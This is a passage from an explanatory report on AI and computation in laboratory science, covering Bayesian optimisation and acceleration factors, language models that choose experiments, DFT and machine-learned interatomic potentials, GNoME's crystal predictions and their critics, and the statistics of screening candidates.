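This was an easy problem because only two ingredients varied and each had a smooth effect. The team also didn't run a random search for comparison, so the result doesn't show how many trials the method saved.

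A later run with three salts shows that exploring can use up experiments on worse mixtures. The software had already found mixtures close to the 25 °C target when it chose one from a region where the model's predictions were uncertain. That mixture missed by 0.8 degrees, and the next one missed by 1.3. After refitting the model with both results, the software chose a mixture that gave 25.04 °C.

### Measuring the saving

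To find out how many trials a method saves, researchers compare it with a reference strategy, often random choice. The acceleration factor compares the number of trials that each strategy needs to reach the same result y:

AF(y) = n_reference / n_method

The enhancement factor compares the best results that the two strategies have found after the same number of trials n:

EF(n) = y_method / y_reference

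If random search needs 120 trials to reach a yield of 80% and Bayesian optimisation needs 20, the acceleration factor is 6. If random search has reached only 60% by its 20th trial, the enhancement factor at that point is 80/60, or about 1.3.

Random search makes a convenient reference because a formula predicts how it will perform. Let F(y) be the fraction of candidates that score no higher than y. One random trial fails to beat y with probability F(y), so n trials all fail with probability F(y)ⁿ. The typical best result after n trials is the value of y that random search has an even chance of beating:

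½ = F(y)ⁿ

For a one-in-a-million candidate, F(y) is 0.999999. Solving for n gives ln(½) / ln(0.999999), or about 693,000 trials. At 200 trials a day, roughly the pace of the GPT-5 campaign at Ginkgo, that would take 9.5 years. An acceleration factor of 6 would cut it to about 1.6 years.

| Candidates that are good enough | Random trials for an even chance | Time at 200 a day | Time with a factor of 6 |
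|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 3.5 days | 0.6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | 5 weeks | 6 days |
| 1 in a million | 693,147 | 9.5 years | 1.6 years |

A 95% chance of finding the one-in-a-million candidate, rather than an even chance, would require about 3 million random trials, which would take 41 years.

In a review covering 42 studies and 63 benchmarks, Adesiji and colleagues found a median acceleration factor of six. The factors range from 1.3 to 100 and tend to be higher when a laboratory has more things to vary.

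Of the 33 acceleration factors that the review lists, only seven come from studies it classes as experimental, meaning a laboratory ran both strategies. The other 26 come from replaying stored results or from calculations. Only two of the seven used random search as the reference, and one of those may be misclassified, because the review elsewhere describes that study as using an existing dataset.

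The median also combines factors measured against different references, including evenly spaced grids, human researchers and other algorithms. The 19 factors measured against random search alone have a median of 5. The seven factors from physical experiments have a median of 18, but they are too few, and their problems too different, to show that physical searches gain more.

### Why the factor is not a constant

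Even a single set of experiments can give different acceleration factors, depending on the target. In one study in the review, researchers searched for a tough mechanical structure by testing 600 designs on a grid, each three times, and compared this with Bayesian optimisation. The acceleration factor was 18 when the target was the best design on the grid, and 56 when it was the best design Bayesian optimisation had found within a time limit.

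The structure of the problem matters even more. Suppose a recipe has six ingredients and each can take ten amounts, which gives a million possible recipes. If each ingredient affects the result independently and measurements are exact, a chemist can find the best recipe by starting with any one and testing the nine other amounts of each ingredient, one ingredient at a time. This takes 55 trials, including the starting recipe. Compared with 693,000 random trials, that is an acceleration factor of more than 12,000.

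At the other extreme, one recipe works and all the others give exactly zero. A failed trial then gives no clue about which recipe to try next, so no method can do much better than random search. Keeping a list of failures to avoid repeating them helps a little, but the laboratory still needs 500,000 trials for an even chance of success.

Most real problems fall in between. In simulations of a search for a single peak, Adesiji and colleagues found that Bayesian optimisation needed more trials to find sharper peaks, but its advantage over random search was also larger for them. Noise added the most trials when the peak was sharp.

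The acceleration factors in the review come mostly from searches much shorter than 100,000 trials, so applying a factor of 6 to the one-in-a-million example extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The factor there could be much higher or close to 1, depending on how much one result reveals about other candidates.

The advantage also changes during a search. In the studies reviewed, the enhancement factor peaked after about 10 to 20 experiments per dimension, where a dimension is one thing the laboratory can vary. For a recipe with five adjustable ingredients, that is 50 to 100 experiments. Random search then starts to catch up, because it also finds good candidates eventually.

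When its advantage over random search was largest, Bayesian optimisation had usually found a result between one and two times as good. This ratio is limited because no method can exceed the best possible result, and a single random trial typically gives the median. If the median yield is 40%, the ratio can't exceed 2.5, because the yield can't exceed 100%.

### Bigger batches mean fewer chances to adapt

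In its basic form, Bayesian optimisation chooses one trial at a time, which works well when trials are quick. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a robot that mixed and measured coloured dyes in about four and a half minutes per trial. It ran 48 trials one after another in around four hours, and the software could use all earlier results when choosing each mixture.

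The same approach would be very slow with Ginkgo's 20-hour incubation. The table shows three ways to run 96 trials if each round takes 20 hours.

| Batch size | Rounds | Total time | Chances to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 80 days | 95 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 days | 11 |
| 96 | 1 | 20 hours | 0 |

For a recipe with five ingredients, a single 96-well plate uses up nearly all of the 50 to 100 trials in which choosing experiments well helps most. In a more extreme case, the GPT-5 campaign tested tens of thousands of mixtures with only five chances to adapt.

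Bigger batches can save time but use more materials, so their value depends on which the laboratory is short of. Suppose a search runs eight trials at once and, because it chooses them with less information, needs 50% more trials than a search that runs one at a time. It still finishes in less than a fifth of the time, and it would save time with anything less than eight times as many trials. But it also costs 50% more in chemicals. Large batches therefore suit trials that are both slow and cheap.

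The software also has to avoid filling a batch with near-copies. The eight candidates with the highest expected improvement may be almost the same mixture, so testing one would reveal most of what the other seven could. One solution is Thompson sampling, which draws several curves that all fit the data so far and picks the best candidate according to each. The curves differ most where the laboratory has few results, so the choices tend to spread out.

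In *Agentic Resource Allocation for Batch Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization in Autonomous Materials Discovery*, Robinson, Padhy and colleagues (2026) divide each batch of alloys into two groups. The first contains alloys that the model predicts will perform well. The second contains alloys that look promising but whose performance is uncertain, with preference given to those unlike the alloys already chosen.

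### Information gained per unit cost

A trial can be useful even if its result is poor. If a failed reaction shows that a whole group of solvents won't work, the chemist can stop testing them. The acceleration factor and the enhancement factor don't directly measure this benefit, because both depend only on the best result so far.

*Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes a measure that does:

RoE = ΔI / C

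ΔI is the information gained, measured for example by how much the model's uncertainty falls. C is the amount of resources used, which can include time, chemicals, money and computing. A laboratory can report the return separately for each resource or combine the resources using stated weights.

Information is often measured in bits. If a million recipes are equally likely to be the best, identifying the right one takes about 20 bits, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. An experiment that rules out half of the remaining recipes provides one bit. If the experiment costs $50, it provides 0.02 bits per dollar, even if the recipe it tested had zero yield.

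Twenty such experiments would be enough to find the best recipe. But when only one recipe works and failures give no hints, the first test provides just 0.00002 bits of information on average. This is why two searches with the same number of candidates can need very different numbers of trials.

A weakness of this measure is that the information gain depends on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, so a model that becomes too confident will seem to have learned a lot. *Return on Experiment* therefore asks researchers to check and report whether the model's stated uncertainties match its errors. The method can also help researchers choose between cheap and costly measurements of the same candidate.

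Gaining information can conflict with finding a good result quickly. Robinson and colleagues tested this on two families of alloys. Batches that mixed promising and uncertain alloys yielded much more information than batches of only promising ones, with a proportionally smaller loss in speed and quality. Having language models adjust the mix as results, budgets and deadlines changed worked better than using a fixed split.

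In these simulated campaigns, a trained model supplied exact answers in place of measurements, so they leave out the noise and failures of a real laboratory. The best balance also depends on whether the knowledge will be used again. A company that needs one good alloy by next month has little use for knowledge about the others, but a laboratory that will study the same elements for years could use it in every later search.

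### Why reinforcement learning needs so many more trials

AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess, while Xu and colleagues needed 16 mixtures. Physical loops can take more trials than that. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), an AI agent ran 151 experiments in 20.8 hours to set up an NMR instrument. AlphaZero still played about 290,000 times as many games.

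Much of the difference comes from what each search has to learn. Bayesian optimisation looks for one good setting of a few variables, whereas AlphaZero had to learn what to do in a huge variety of positions, and the result of a game only roughly indicated which moves had been good.

Bayesian optimisation also assumes from the start that similar candidates behave similarly, so each result helps it predict how untested candidates nearby will behave. AlphaZero's network had to learn which positions were alike, and in chess, moving one pawn can turn a winning position into a losing one.

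The two methods also use computing time differently. In the dye experiment, Bayesian optimisation took 16 seconds to choose each mixture. This hardly matters when the robot needs four and a half minutes for a trial, but choosing 44 million trials at that rate would take 22 years. The calculation slows down as data accumulate. Fitting an ordinary Gaussian process to twice as many results takes about eight times as long.

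A method that makes excellent use of each trial can be a poor choice when trials take almost no time or money. Some self-driving labs have also used reinforcement learning, but a laboratory that runs a few hundred trials a day could not train a program the way DeepMind trained AlphaZero.

### What language models add

A chemist's prior knowledge is valuable early in a search. Adesiji and colleagues describe a comparison between 50 expert chemists and Bayesian optimisation software, using stored results for a reaction. Over the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher. By the 15th, the software was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments, it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

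Language models are trained on a great deal of chemistry writing, so they might offer the same head start. The simplest approach is to have a language model choose the starting points and use Bayesian optimisation for the rest. In *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026), a model used published papers to propose which conditions to vary and where to begin. With the same number of samples, searches that started this way did consistently better than ones that started from points spread evenly over the possible conditions.

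Other researchers have let language models choose every experiment. Most of these tests use datasets in which chemists have already tried all or nearly all of the combinations, so a computer can look up the result of any choice. This makes it easy to repeat a search many times and average the results, which reduces the effect of luck.

*Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 language models with several versions of Bayesian optimisation in searches of 20 rounds. On five datasets with a single goal, the best language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation. Their advantage was greatest when fewer than 5% of the combinations worked well. Bayesian optimisation did better on a sixth dataset, where the search had to increase one product while reducing another.

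Akke, Yang and colleagues found a smaller benefit in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026). They tested five language models on seven datasets, with ten rounds of three to ten trials each. To separate chemical knowledge from general skill at searching, they gave the models the same problems in different forms. One version named the real chemicals, and another replaced them with unrelated words, such as types of car, animal or tree, so that knowing chemistry didn't help.

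On average, knowing the chemistry saved about one batch of experiments. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6 batches, so the true benefit could be zero. No language model outperformed the best statistical method on average, although the models did better on two of the seven datasets.

The results may differ partly because the language models were compared against different methods. MacKnight and colleagues used one general-purpose package for Bayesian optimisation. Akke and colleagues mostly used methods that other researchers had developed for those datasets, and compared the language models with the best of them. A laboratory with a new problem won't have a method tuned to it, so MacKnight and colleagues' comparison may be closer to its situation.

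If the estimated saving of one batch is right, it shortens a ten-round search by about a tenth. That is less than a day when a round takes 20 hours, but six weeks when each round depends on a cell culture that takes six weeks to respond.

Akke and colleagues also found out why the models didn't do better. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, but they usually chose candidates close to ones they had already tested. Some of their knowledge was also misleading. Two models consistently avoided the ingredient that gave the best results in one reaction.

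When the researchers removed the list of past results and let a model learn about them only through a statistical tool, the model explored more widely, but its results did not clearly improve. The five models were older than GPT-6 Astra, which the Toronto group used to set up its laboratory, and newer models may search better.

It is unclear how much language models learn from the results. According to Akke and colleagues, *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) found that open-source models did just as well when researchers shuffled the results among the candidates. This suggests that the models were relying on what they already knew. Akke and colleagues offer another explanation. Shuffling leaves the same candidates in the list, so a model that tends to stay close to that list would behave in much the same way.

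Comparisons using physical experiments are rarer, and they don't settle the question. In the dye experiment, Qin and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, with Bayesian optimisation. Each had 48 trials to match the colour of three target mixtures, judged by how much light the mixtures absorbed at three wavelengths.

| Target | Trials with Bayesian optimisation | Trials with Claude |
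|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 |

Claude was clearly ahead of Bayesian optimisation. Knowledge of colour doesn't explain the lead, because the researchers hid the nature of the task and called the quantities x and y. Claude began with an equal mixture of all four liquids, then tried each liquid alone. Bayesian optimisation began with 12 random mixtures, which used up more of its trials. Without these starting trials, the counts are 9 and 5 for the first target, and 22 and 18 for the second.

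Claude also wrote programs to fit several kinds of curve to the data, including ones that level off at high concentrations. It could have used Bayesian optimisation itself but never did. Its three searches cost $20.83 in total, or about 14 cents a trial. Qin and colleagues ran each method only once per target, so luck may explain some of the difference.

The agent that ran the flow reactor for Müller and colleagues used fewer than half as many reactions as the campaign directed by people, but stopped at a lower yield. Even when both campaigns had spent the same amount on consumables, the one directed by people had reached a yield of 63.9%, compared with 58.8% for the agent. Both used Bayesian optimisation, so the comparison mainly tested how well an agent can manage the method. The agent wasted fewer reactions, with two zero yields compared with 27.

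Müller and colleagues also describe a harder test by Andrew Cooper and others, in which a language model and a team of chemists each searched for a better catalyst, with 25 things to vary and a limit of 160 experiments. The chemists tried a wider range of mixtures, and their best catalyst was more active on average than those from two runs with the language model. The model concentrated on a narrow group of mixtures, as the models tested by Akke and colleagues had, and made reasoning errors that only people noticed.

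The chemists spent 34.7 person-hours deciding what to test in their 160 experiments, while the language model spent about one hour and completed experiments at twice the rate. In that laboratory, the model shortened the time between experiments but did not reduce the number needed to match the chemists.

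## What it costs to simulate materials and molecules, and where the answers are wrong

A laboratory could skip many experiments if a computer could predict their results. Physicists have known the basic equations for electrons and atomic nuclei since the 1920s, so in principle a program could calculate how a material behaves. But solving them exactly takes too much computing for anything larger than a few atoms, so researchers use approximations, which are still slow and sometimes wrong.

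### Calculating the electrons

The standard approximation is density functional theory (DFT). It works with the density n of the electrons, meaning how many of them occupy each region of space on average, and writes the energy of a material as

E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + U[n] + E_xc[n]

T is the energy of the electrons' motion, V is the energy of their attraction to the nuclei, and U is the energy of the repulsion within the electron cloud. The last term, the exchange-correlation energy, covers the remaining quantum effects. Nobody has an exact formula for it that is practical to compute, so researchers choose among approximate ones.

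The program starts with an estimate of the electron density, calculates how electrons would behave in the field that density creates, and uses the resulting density as the next estimate. Once the density stops changing, the program has the energy and the force on each atom. To find the shape of a crystal, it moves the atoms in the direction of the forces and repeats the calculation until the forces almost vanish. Researchers call this relaxing the structure.

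The computation needed for a simulation grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, according to *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025). Simulating twice as many atoms of the same kind therefore takes about eight times as much computation, and simulating ten times as many takes about 1,000 times as much. The growth is cubic because the program has to keep the wave that describes each electron distinct from all the others. The number of pairs of waves grows with the square of the number of electrons, and the work of comparing each pair grows too.

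In the 1990s, a DFT calculation took hours per structure on a supercomputer, according to *Materials Informatics* (Lookman, Liu and Gao, 2026). Computers are much faster now, but large or accurate calculations still take a long time. Levine and colleagues, based mainly at Meta, used billions of core-hours (one processor core running for an hour) to run more than 140 million DFT calculations on molecules and clusters of up to 350 atoms. Each calculation covered only one arrangement of the atoms. If the total was two billion core-hours, the average calculation took about 14.

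### Following atoms through time

To study how a material melts, or how ions move through a battery, researchers use molecular dynamics. The program calculates the force F on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance and repeats. A common rule for an atom of mass m at position x is

x(t + Δt) = 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + (F/m)Δt²

The first two terms give the position the atom would reach if no force acted on it, and the last adds the effect of the force. The time step Δt has to be much shorter than the period of the fastest vibration in the material. A hydrogen atom can vibrate once in about ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so a typical step is about one femtosecond. Simulating a microsecond then takes a billion steps.

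Each step of a simulation starts where the last one ended, so the steps have to run in order. Extra chips can simulate more atoms or more samples, but beyond a certain point they do little to speed up a single run, so researchers have to wait for a long simulation as they would for a slow experiment.

In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals* (2026), Usman, Suleymanova and colleagues simulated a cadmium selenide crystal of 149 atoms, about two nanometres across. With density functional theory (DFT), each time step took about 20 seconds to compute. At one femtosecond per step, simulating a nanosecond would take 231 days, and simulating a microsecond would take more than 600 years.

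### Machine-learned potentials

A machine-learned potential is a model, usually a neural network, trained on DFT results to predict energies and forces. It typically assigns each atom an energy that depends on its neighbours, then adds up these energies. Doubling the number of atoms therefore only about doubles the computation.

Usman and colleagues trained five kinds of potential on 1,000 arrangements of their crystal. The potentials needed 6 to 65 milliseconds per step, so simulating a nanosecond takes about 2 to 18 hours. That is roughly 300 to 3,000 times faster than DFT, although the ratio depends on the hardware each method ran on.

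The fastest potentials can now simulate much more in the same time. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *ILMlip*, found that most of the computing time goes on work repeated for every pair of neighbouring atoms, so they designed their potential to minimise this work. For example, it counts only 18 neighbours for each atom in copper, instead of the 78 within six ångströms (0.6 nanometres). On one GPU, a small version simulated 10,000 copper atoms at a rate of one nanosecond in less than 15 minutes. One widely used potential was 920 times slower in the same test, or about nine days per nanosecond.

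Other recent figures fall in between. *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports simulating about 0.36 nanoseconds a day for 10,000 silicon atoms. *AmorphGen* (2026) describes software that creates and relaxes models of amorphous oxides, whose atoms have no regular pattern. The software made 100 structures in 48 minutes to three hours, or 29 to 108 seconds each.

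| Calculation | Atoms | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step with DFT | 149 | About 20 seconds | Usman and colleagues |
| One step with a learned potential | 149 | 6 to 65 milliseconds | Usman and colleagues |
| Creating and relaxing one amorphous oxide | 270 to 648 | 29 to 108 seconds | *AmorphGen* |
| One nanosecond of silicon | 10,000 | 2.8 days | *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer* |
| One nanosecond of copper | 10,000 | Under 15 minutes | Hänseroth and Dreßler |

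An hour on an H100 GPU cost $2.74 in October 2026. At that price, each amorphous structure would cost 2 to 8 cents. This is at least 10,000 times the cost of a trial with the simulated four-legged robot, but much less than the €4.26 for chemicals and solvent in one flow reactor reaction.

These simulations also run far slower than real time, unlike the spacecraft simulator described earlier. Even the fast copper simulation is almost a trillion times slower.

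A fast potential can also fail partway through a run. Usman and colleagues tested five, and the one with the smallest force errors did not stay stable for a nanosecond, even after they added 95 atomic arrangements to its training data. Another with larger force errors completed the run with no extra data. A small error can move atoms into an arrangement unlike any in the training data, where the next error is larger, and these errors can build up over a million steps.

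### GNoME and its 381,000 crystals

In November 2023, DeepMind's GNoME project (graph networks for materials exploration) used neural networks and DFT to search for new stable crystals on a very large scale. A crystal is stable here if no combination of other materials with the same overall composition has a lower energy.

In an invented example, a compound AB could split into two others:

3 AB → A₂B + AB₂

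Suppose that, relative to the pure elements, A₂B has an energy of −400 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom and AB₂ has −500. A mixture of the two with the same overall composition as AB averages −450. If AB has an energy of −470, it is 20 meV per atom below the mixture and counts as stable. An error of 30 meV per atom in AB's energy could reverse that result. The energies of the most stable materials at every composition form a boundary called the convex hull, and a new crystal whose energy falls below the existing hull becomes part of an updated hull.

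*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a program that generated more than a billion candidate crystals by taking known crystals and replacing some or all of the atoms of one element with another. Even if DFT needed only one core-hour per candidate, checking them all on 1,000 cores would take more than 114 years.

Neural networks therefore filtered the candidates first. Each network predicted a crystal's energy from a graph in which the points were atoms and lines joined atoms less than four ångströms apart. GNoME used ten networks and took the median prediction. It then used DFT to check the most promising candidates, and the results became training data for the next round. A separate branch started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random structures for each promising formula.

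Over six rounds, the share of chosen structures that proved stable in DFT calculations rose from less than 6% to more than 80%. The networks' average error in energy fell from 21 to 11 meV per atom.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates from altering known crystals | More than 1 billion |
| Structures stable compared with earlier databases | 2.2 million |
| New structures on the updated hull | 381,000 |
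| Structures that other researchers had independently made | 736 |

The count fell from 2.2 million to 381,000 because many of the discovered materials would decompose into others among the discoveries. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, DeepMind's Merchant and Cubuk (2023) described the remainder as "380,000 stable materials that could power future technologies". The paper identified 528 promising lithium-ion conductors among them, which might be useful in batteries.

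The 736 matches are good evidence that the method can find real crystals. But other researchers made those crystals without using GNoME's predictions, so the matches don't show how often a laboratory would succeed if it tried to make a new entry.

### The criticism and what followed

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri judged the predictions by novelty, credibility and utility, and found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three standards. They matched each of ten random entries from the database of stable structures to a known type of structure. They also counted more than 41,000 entries, about 11% of the total, that contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. Most of these would have little practical use.

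Their most serious objection was that many of the predicted crystals place similar elements in separate, regular positions. In TbSmSeO₂, for example, terbium and samarium each have their own sites. A chemist who tried to make it would almost certainly find the two elements mixed at random in a structure already known from a lanthanum compound, so GNoME's crystal would be a variation on a known one.

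Cheetham and Seshadri wrote that the method produced credible overall compositions and that they expected some novel compounds among the entries. But they objected to calling the list an expansion of known materials before anyone had made the compounds or shown a use for them. DeepMind said it stood by "all claims" in the paper, Silicon Republic reported.

Later work has strengthened the objection about order. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found that 39,067 of 45,195 GNoME structures contained at least two metals of similar size, which could swap places. It also listed 17 GNoME structures that experimenters had recently made. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) cites predictions that most GNoME structures are prone to this kind of disorder.

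Other projects have run into the same problem as GNoME. Microsoft researchers made a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen to test MatterGen, their AI system for generating crystals. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) cites a reanalysis that assigned the compound to a known disordered family. Chemists had already made a disordered form of it in 1971. The first campaign at A-Lab, which checked its targets against DeepMind's data, led to a similar dispute.

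Physicists at the University of Florida directly tested other databases in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, November 2026). They chose 34 compounds that at least one of three large public databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, then heated some of the samples for a week at 1,000 °C, and used X-rays to identify what had formed.

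| Result | Compounds |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure, or another ordered structure of the same compound | 8 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| A different disordered solid | 1 |
| A mixture of other materials | 11 |
| Not the predicted structure, but not fully identified | 4 |

Other chemists had already reported three of the eight successful compounds. Three others were entirely new, and two had at least some precedent. The count of disordered compounds is slightly uncertain because X-rays barely distinguish neighbouring elements such as iron and cobalt, so three of those ten samples could have the predicted order.

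A failed attempt also doesn't prove that a compound is unstable. The team used one main method, and some ordered structures might form only at lower temperatures, where atoms move too slowly to reach their places within a week.

Success rates vary widely between studies. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier team that made 15 of its 16 predicted compounds, and another that made none of 15. Both teams calculated stability themselves rather than using a public database. The successful team worked within one well-understood chemical family and looked for compounds with large margins of stability. Its six purest products were at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, so they would still have been predicted to be stable if the calculations were off by 30 meV.

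### Where the errors come from

Some errors come from DFT's approximate formula for the exchange-correlation energy. The usual approximations make band gaps, the ranges of energy that a material's electrons can't have, too small. Germanium is a semiconductor, but its gap is small to begin with, and the standard calculation in the Materials Project, a public database, shows it as a metal. A search for semiconductors that relied on this calculation would reject a material that engineers have used in transistors since the 1940s.

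Better formulas take longer to compute. Merchant and colleagues rechecked some of their predictions with one that took about five times as long, and 84% of the crystals with two or three elements still came out as stable.

Databases can also disagree because they include different structures or competing materials. Of the 31 compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues found in more than one database, 14 were stable in one and unstable in another. For two compounds, the margins differed by about 100 meV per atom.

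Temperature causes a different kind of error. DFT searches usually compare energies at absolute zero, but a hot material tends towards the lowest free energy:

F = E − TS

A material's free energy is E − TS, where E is the energy, T is the absolute temperature and S is the entropy, which is larger when atoms can arrange themselves in more ways. If two elements mix at random in equal amounts, mixing lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per mixed atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C, this is 76 meV. Two in five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ are terbium or samarium, so mixing them lowers the free energy by about 30 meV per atom of the whole compound. The ordered crystal would be more stable only if its energy were lower than the mixed crystal's by more than this, which is unlikely for two such similar elements.

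Most calculations also assume a perfect crystal that repeats forever. Real materials have missing atoms, impurities, surfaces and boundaries between grains, and these often determine whether a battery fails or a metal cracks. The relevant sizes range from the spacing between atoms, around 10⁻¹⁰ metres, to parts centimetres across, a factor of about 100 million.

Larger simulations cover only a small part of that range. The 10,000 copper atoms above would form a cube about five nanometres wide. Doubling the width requires eight times as many atoms, which takes about eight times as much computation with a learned potential and 512 times as much with DFT.

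Finally, stability is a poor guide to how to make a material. A strict search for stable crystals would reject diamond because it is slightly less stable than graphite at everyday pressure, even though it lasts indefinitely. Conversely, a stable compound may have no known recipe because its ingredients form something else first and then stop reacting.

Simulating the synthesis itself is out of reach. The robotic laboratory that made lithium compounds heated its samples for 21 hours. At the speed of the fast copper simulation, simulating 21 hours would take about two billion years, even for only 10,000 atoms. *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (Smit and Garcia, 2026) also argues that scarce data and the complexity of synthesis limit what AI can do for materials without chemical insight.

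### Why a large search finds the simulator's mistakes

An error that hardly matters for a typical candidate can matter a great deal for the winner. Suppose a model gives candidate i the score

sᵢ = yᵢ + εᵢ

where yᵢ is its true quality and εᵢ is the model's error. The errors may average zero over all candidates, but a search keeps the candidate with the highest score, and a high score can come from high quality or from a lucky error. *WingBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents search for better wing designs, refers to this as the optimizer's curse.

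The effect is easiest to see when all candidates are equally good, because the winner is then the one with the most favorable error. The table shows how much the model overrates the winner on average if the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 meV per atom.

| Candidates screened | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50 meV |
| 10,000 | 77 meV |
| 1 million | 97 meV |
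| 1 billion | 122 meV |

Real candidates differ in quality, which helps. If true quality also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, and the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, then on average error accounts for a fraction

σ² / (σ² + τ²)

of the winner's apparent lead over a typical candidate. When σ and τ are equal, half the lead is an illusion. When the differences in quality are three times as large as the errors, only a tenth of it is.

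In this simple model, a larger search still finds better candidates, although it overestimates how good they are. The problem is worse when errors are larger for some candidates than for others. *WingBench* points out that its model makes the largest errors on designs far from its training data, which is where a search for better designs tends to go. The highest scores may then come mainly from the model's largest errors.

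Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that a model can predict almost perfectly overall and still rank the worst candidate first. If a model badly overrates one candidate in 10,000, a check of 100 random candidates would miss the problem 99% of the time. But a search of 10,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one overrated candidate, which the model may rank first.

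Ma and Zhao recommend checking the model on the candidates it selects. A researcher repeatedly draws a pool of candidates and measures only the one the model ranks highest. Ma and Zhao tested this on choosing designs and settings for neural networks, where they could look up every true result. Once a model had passed the check, using it cut the number of measurements by a factor of 14 in a campaign of 100 designs, even counting those used to train and check the model. In a materials laboratory, each measurement in the check would be a physical experiment.

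GNoME used DFT to check the crystals its networks chose, rejected those whose stability the networks had overestimated, and trained the networks on the results. This only partly guarded against errors, because nothing in the loop checked DFT itself, so a crystal that DFT wrongly predicted to be stable stayed on the list.

A large search can also repeat one mistake across many entries. Cheetham and Seshadri point out that yttrium and 14 rare-earth elements have very similar chemistry. These 15 elements form 455 possible trios, and each trio can combine in many proportions. A program that treats every ordered arrangement as a separate crystal can therefore list a single disordered family hundreds of times.

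### Why robots cope better with a wrong simulator

Robot simulators make errors too, as the test with the steel ball and the stack of cubes showed. Yet robots trained in simulation often work in the real world straight away. The laws of motion are well known, and much of what engineers don't know is the values of a few quantities, such as friction, weight and motor strength.

Engineers can vary these numbers on purpose, a method called domain randomisation. A controller that works across a range of friction values will probably work on a real floor if the floor's friction falls within that range. The walking robot that stayed upright on wet vinyl learned this way.

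A robot can also correct its mistakes as it moves. If a foot slips, the sensors detect it and the controller changes the next step, so the simulator doesn't have to predict exactly where the foot will land. A predicted crystal can't be corrected this way, and if its calculated energy is wrong by 30 meV, it may never form.

Materials researchers can do something similar to domain randomisation by checking a crystal with several models. GNoME compared the predictions of ten networks and rechecked some crystals with a second DFT formula. A crystal that is stable in every model is a safer choice than one that is stable in only one. But this works only if the models have different errors. Both DFT calculations assumed a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, so comparing them couldn't show whether the atoms would mix in a furnace.

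The equations for electrons in materials are at least as well established as those for a robot's legs. Simulating materials is difficult because solving these equations for enough atoms over enough time takes a lot of computation, though learned potentials are quickly reducing the amount needed.

In Matbench Discovery, a common test, a model predicts which of about 250,000 hypothetical crystals are stable. The score, called F1, reaches 1 only if the model finds every stable crystal and labels no unstable ones as stable. According to Hänseroth and Dreßler, the best score rose from 0.57 to 0.94 in about three years. But the correct answers come from DFT, so the score doesn't measure how often a laboratory could make the crystals.

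A potential can also reproduce DFT's mistakes. Hänseroth and Dreßler's potentials underestimated the densities of molten alkali chlorides by 11% to 18%, partly because the DFT formula used to generate the training data leaves out a weak attraction between atoms. However, one version predicted the melting points of seven metals and salts with an average error of 58 °C.

Comparisons with experiments on molecular crystals are more encouraging. *FastCSP* (2025) generated thousands of possible crystal structures for each of 38 compounds and ranked them with a learned potential. For the 26 compounds with only one known structure in the test, that structure ranked first in 14 cases and in the top five in another nine. The potential ranked structures about as well as DFT did. For flexible molecules, FastCSP can also correct the energies using a version of the potential trained on the more accurate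 calculations of Levine and colleagues, so better data can remove some of the errors that come from a potential's training data.

Faster calculations also let researchers examine what earlier searches left out. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a learned potential to test whether the atoms in each predicted crystal would return to their places after a small push. For eight of the 34 compounds, every supposedly stable structure failed this test, and none of those compounds formed in the laboratory.

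The team then combined this test with two others, a low predicted chance of disorder and an energy below the hull in one database. Eight of the 11 compounds that passed all three tests formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team found this rule in the same 34 results, so it may work less well on new compounds, but it needed no new DFT calculations.

Simulation is therefore becoming more useful for finding which ordered crystals are stable and which will stay ordered. It has improved much more slowly at predicting which recipe will produce them. Even with an interatomic potential 1,000 times faster than the one used to simulate copper, following 10,000 atoms through a day in the furnace would take two million years.

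## Using calculation to decide what to test

Most laboratories that search for new materials or molecules combine calculation with experiment. They run a quick calculation on every candidate and a more precise one on the promising ones, then make only the best. GNoME's neural networks and its DFT checks were the first two stages of such a search. How much laboratory work this saves depends on how often the calculations are right.

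### What a filter gains

Let p be the hit rate, the share of all candidates that would succeed in the laboratory. A calculation passes a share s of these hits. It also passes a share f of the failures, its false-alarm rate. Hits that pass make up a fraction sp of all candidates, and failures that pass make up f(1 − p), so the hit rate after filtering is

p′ = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

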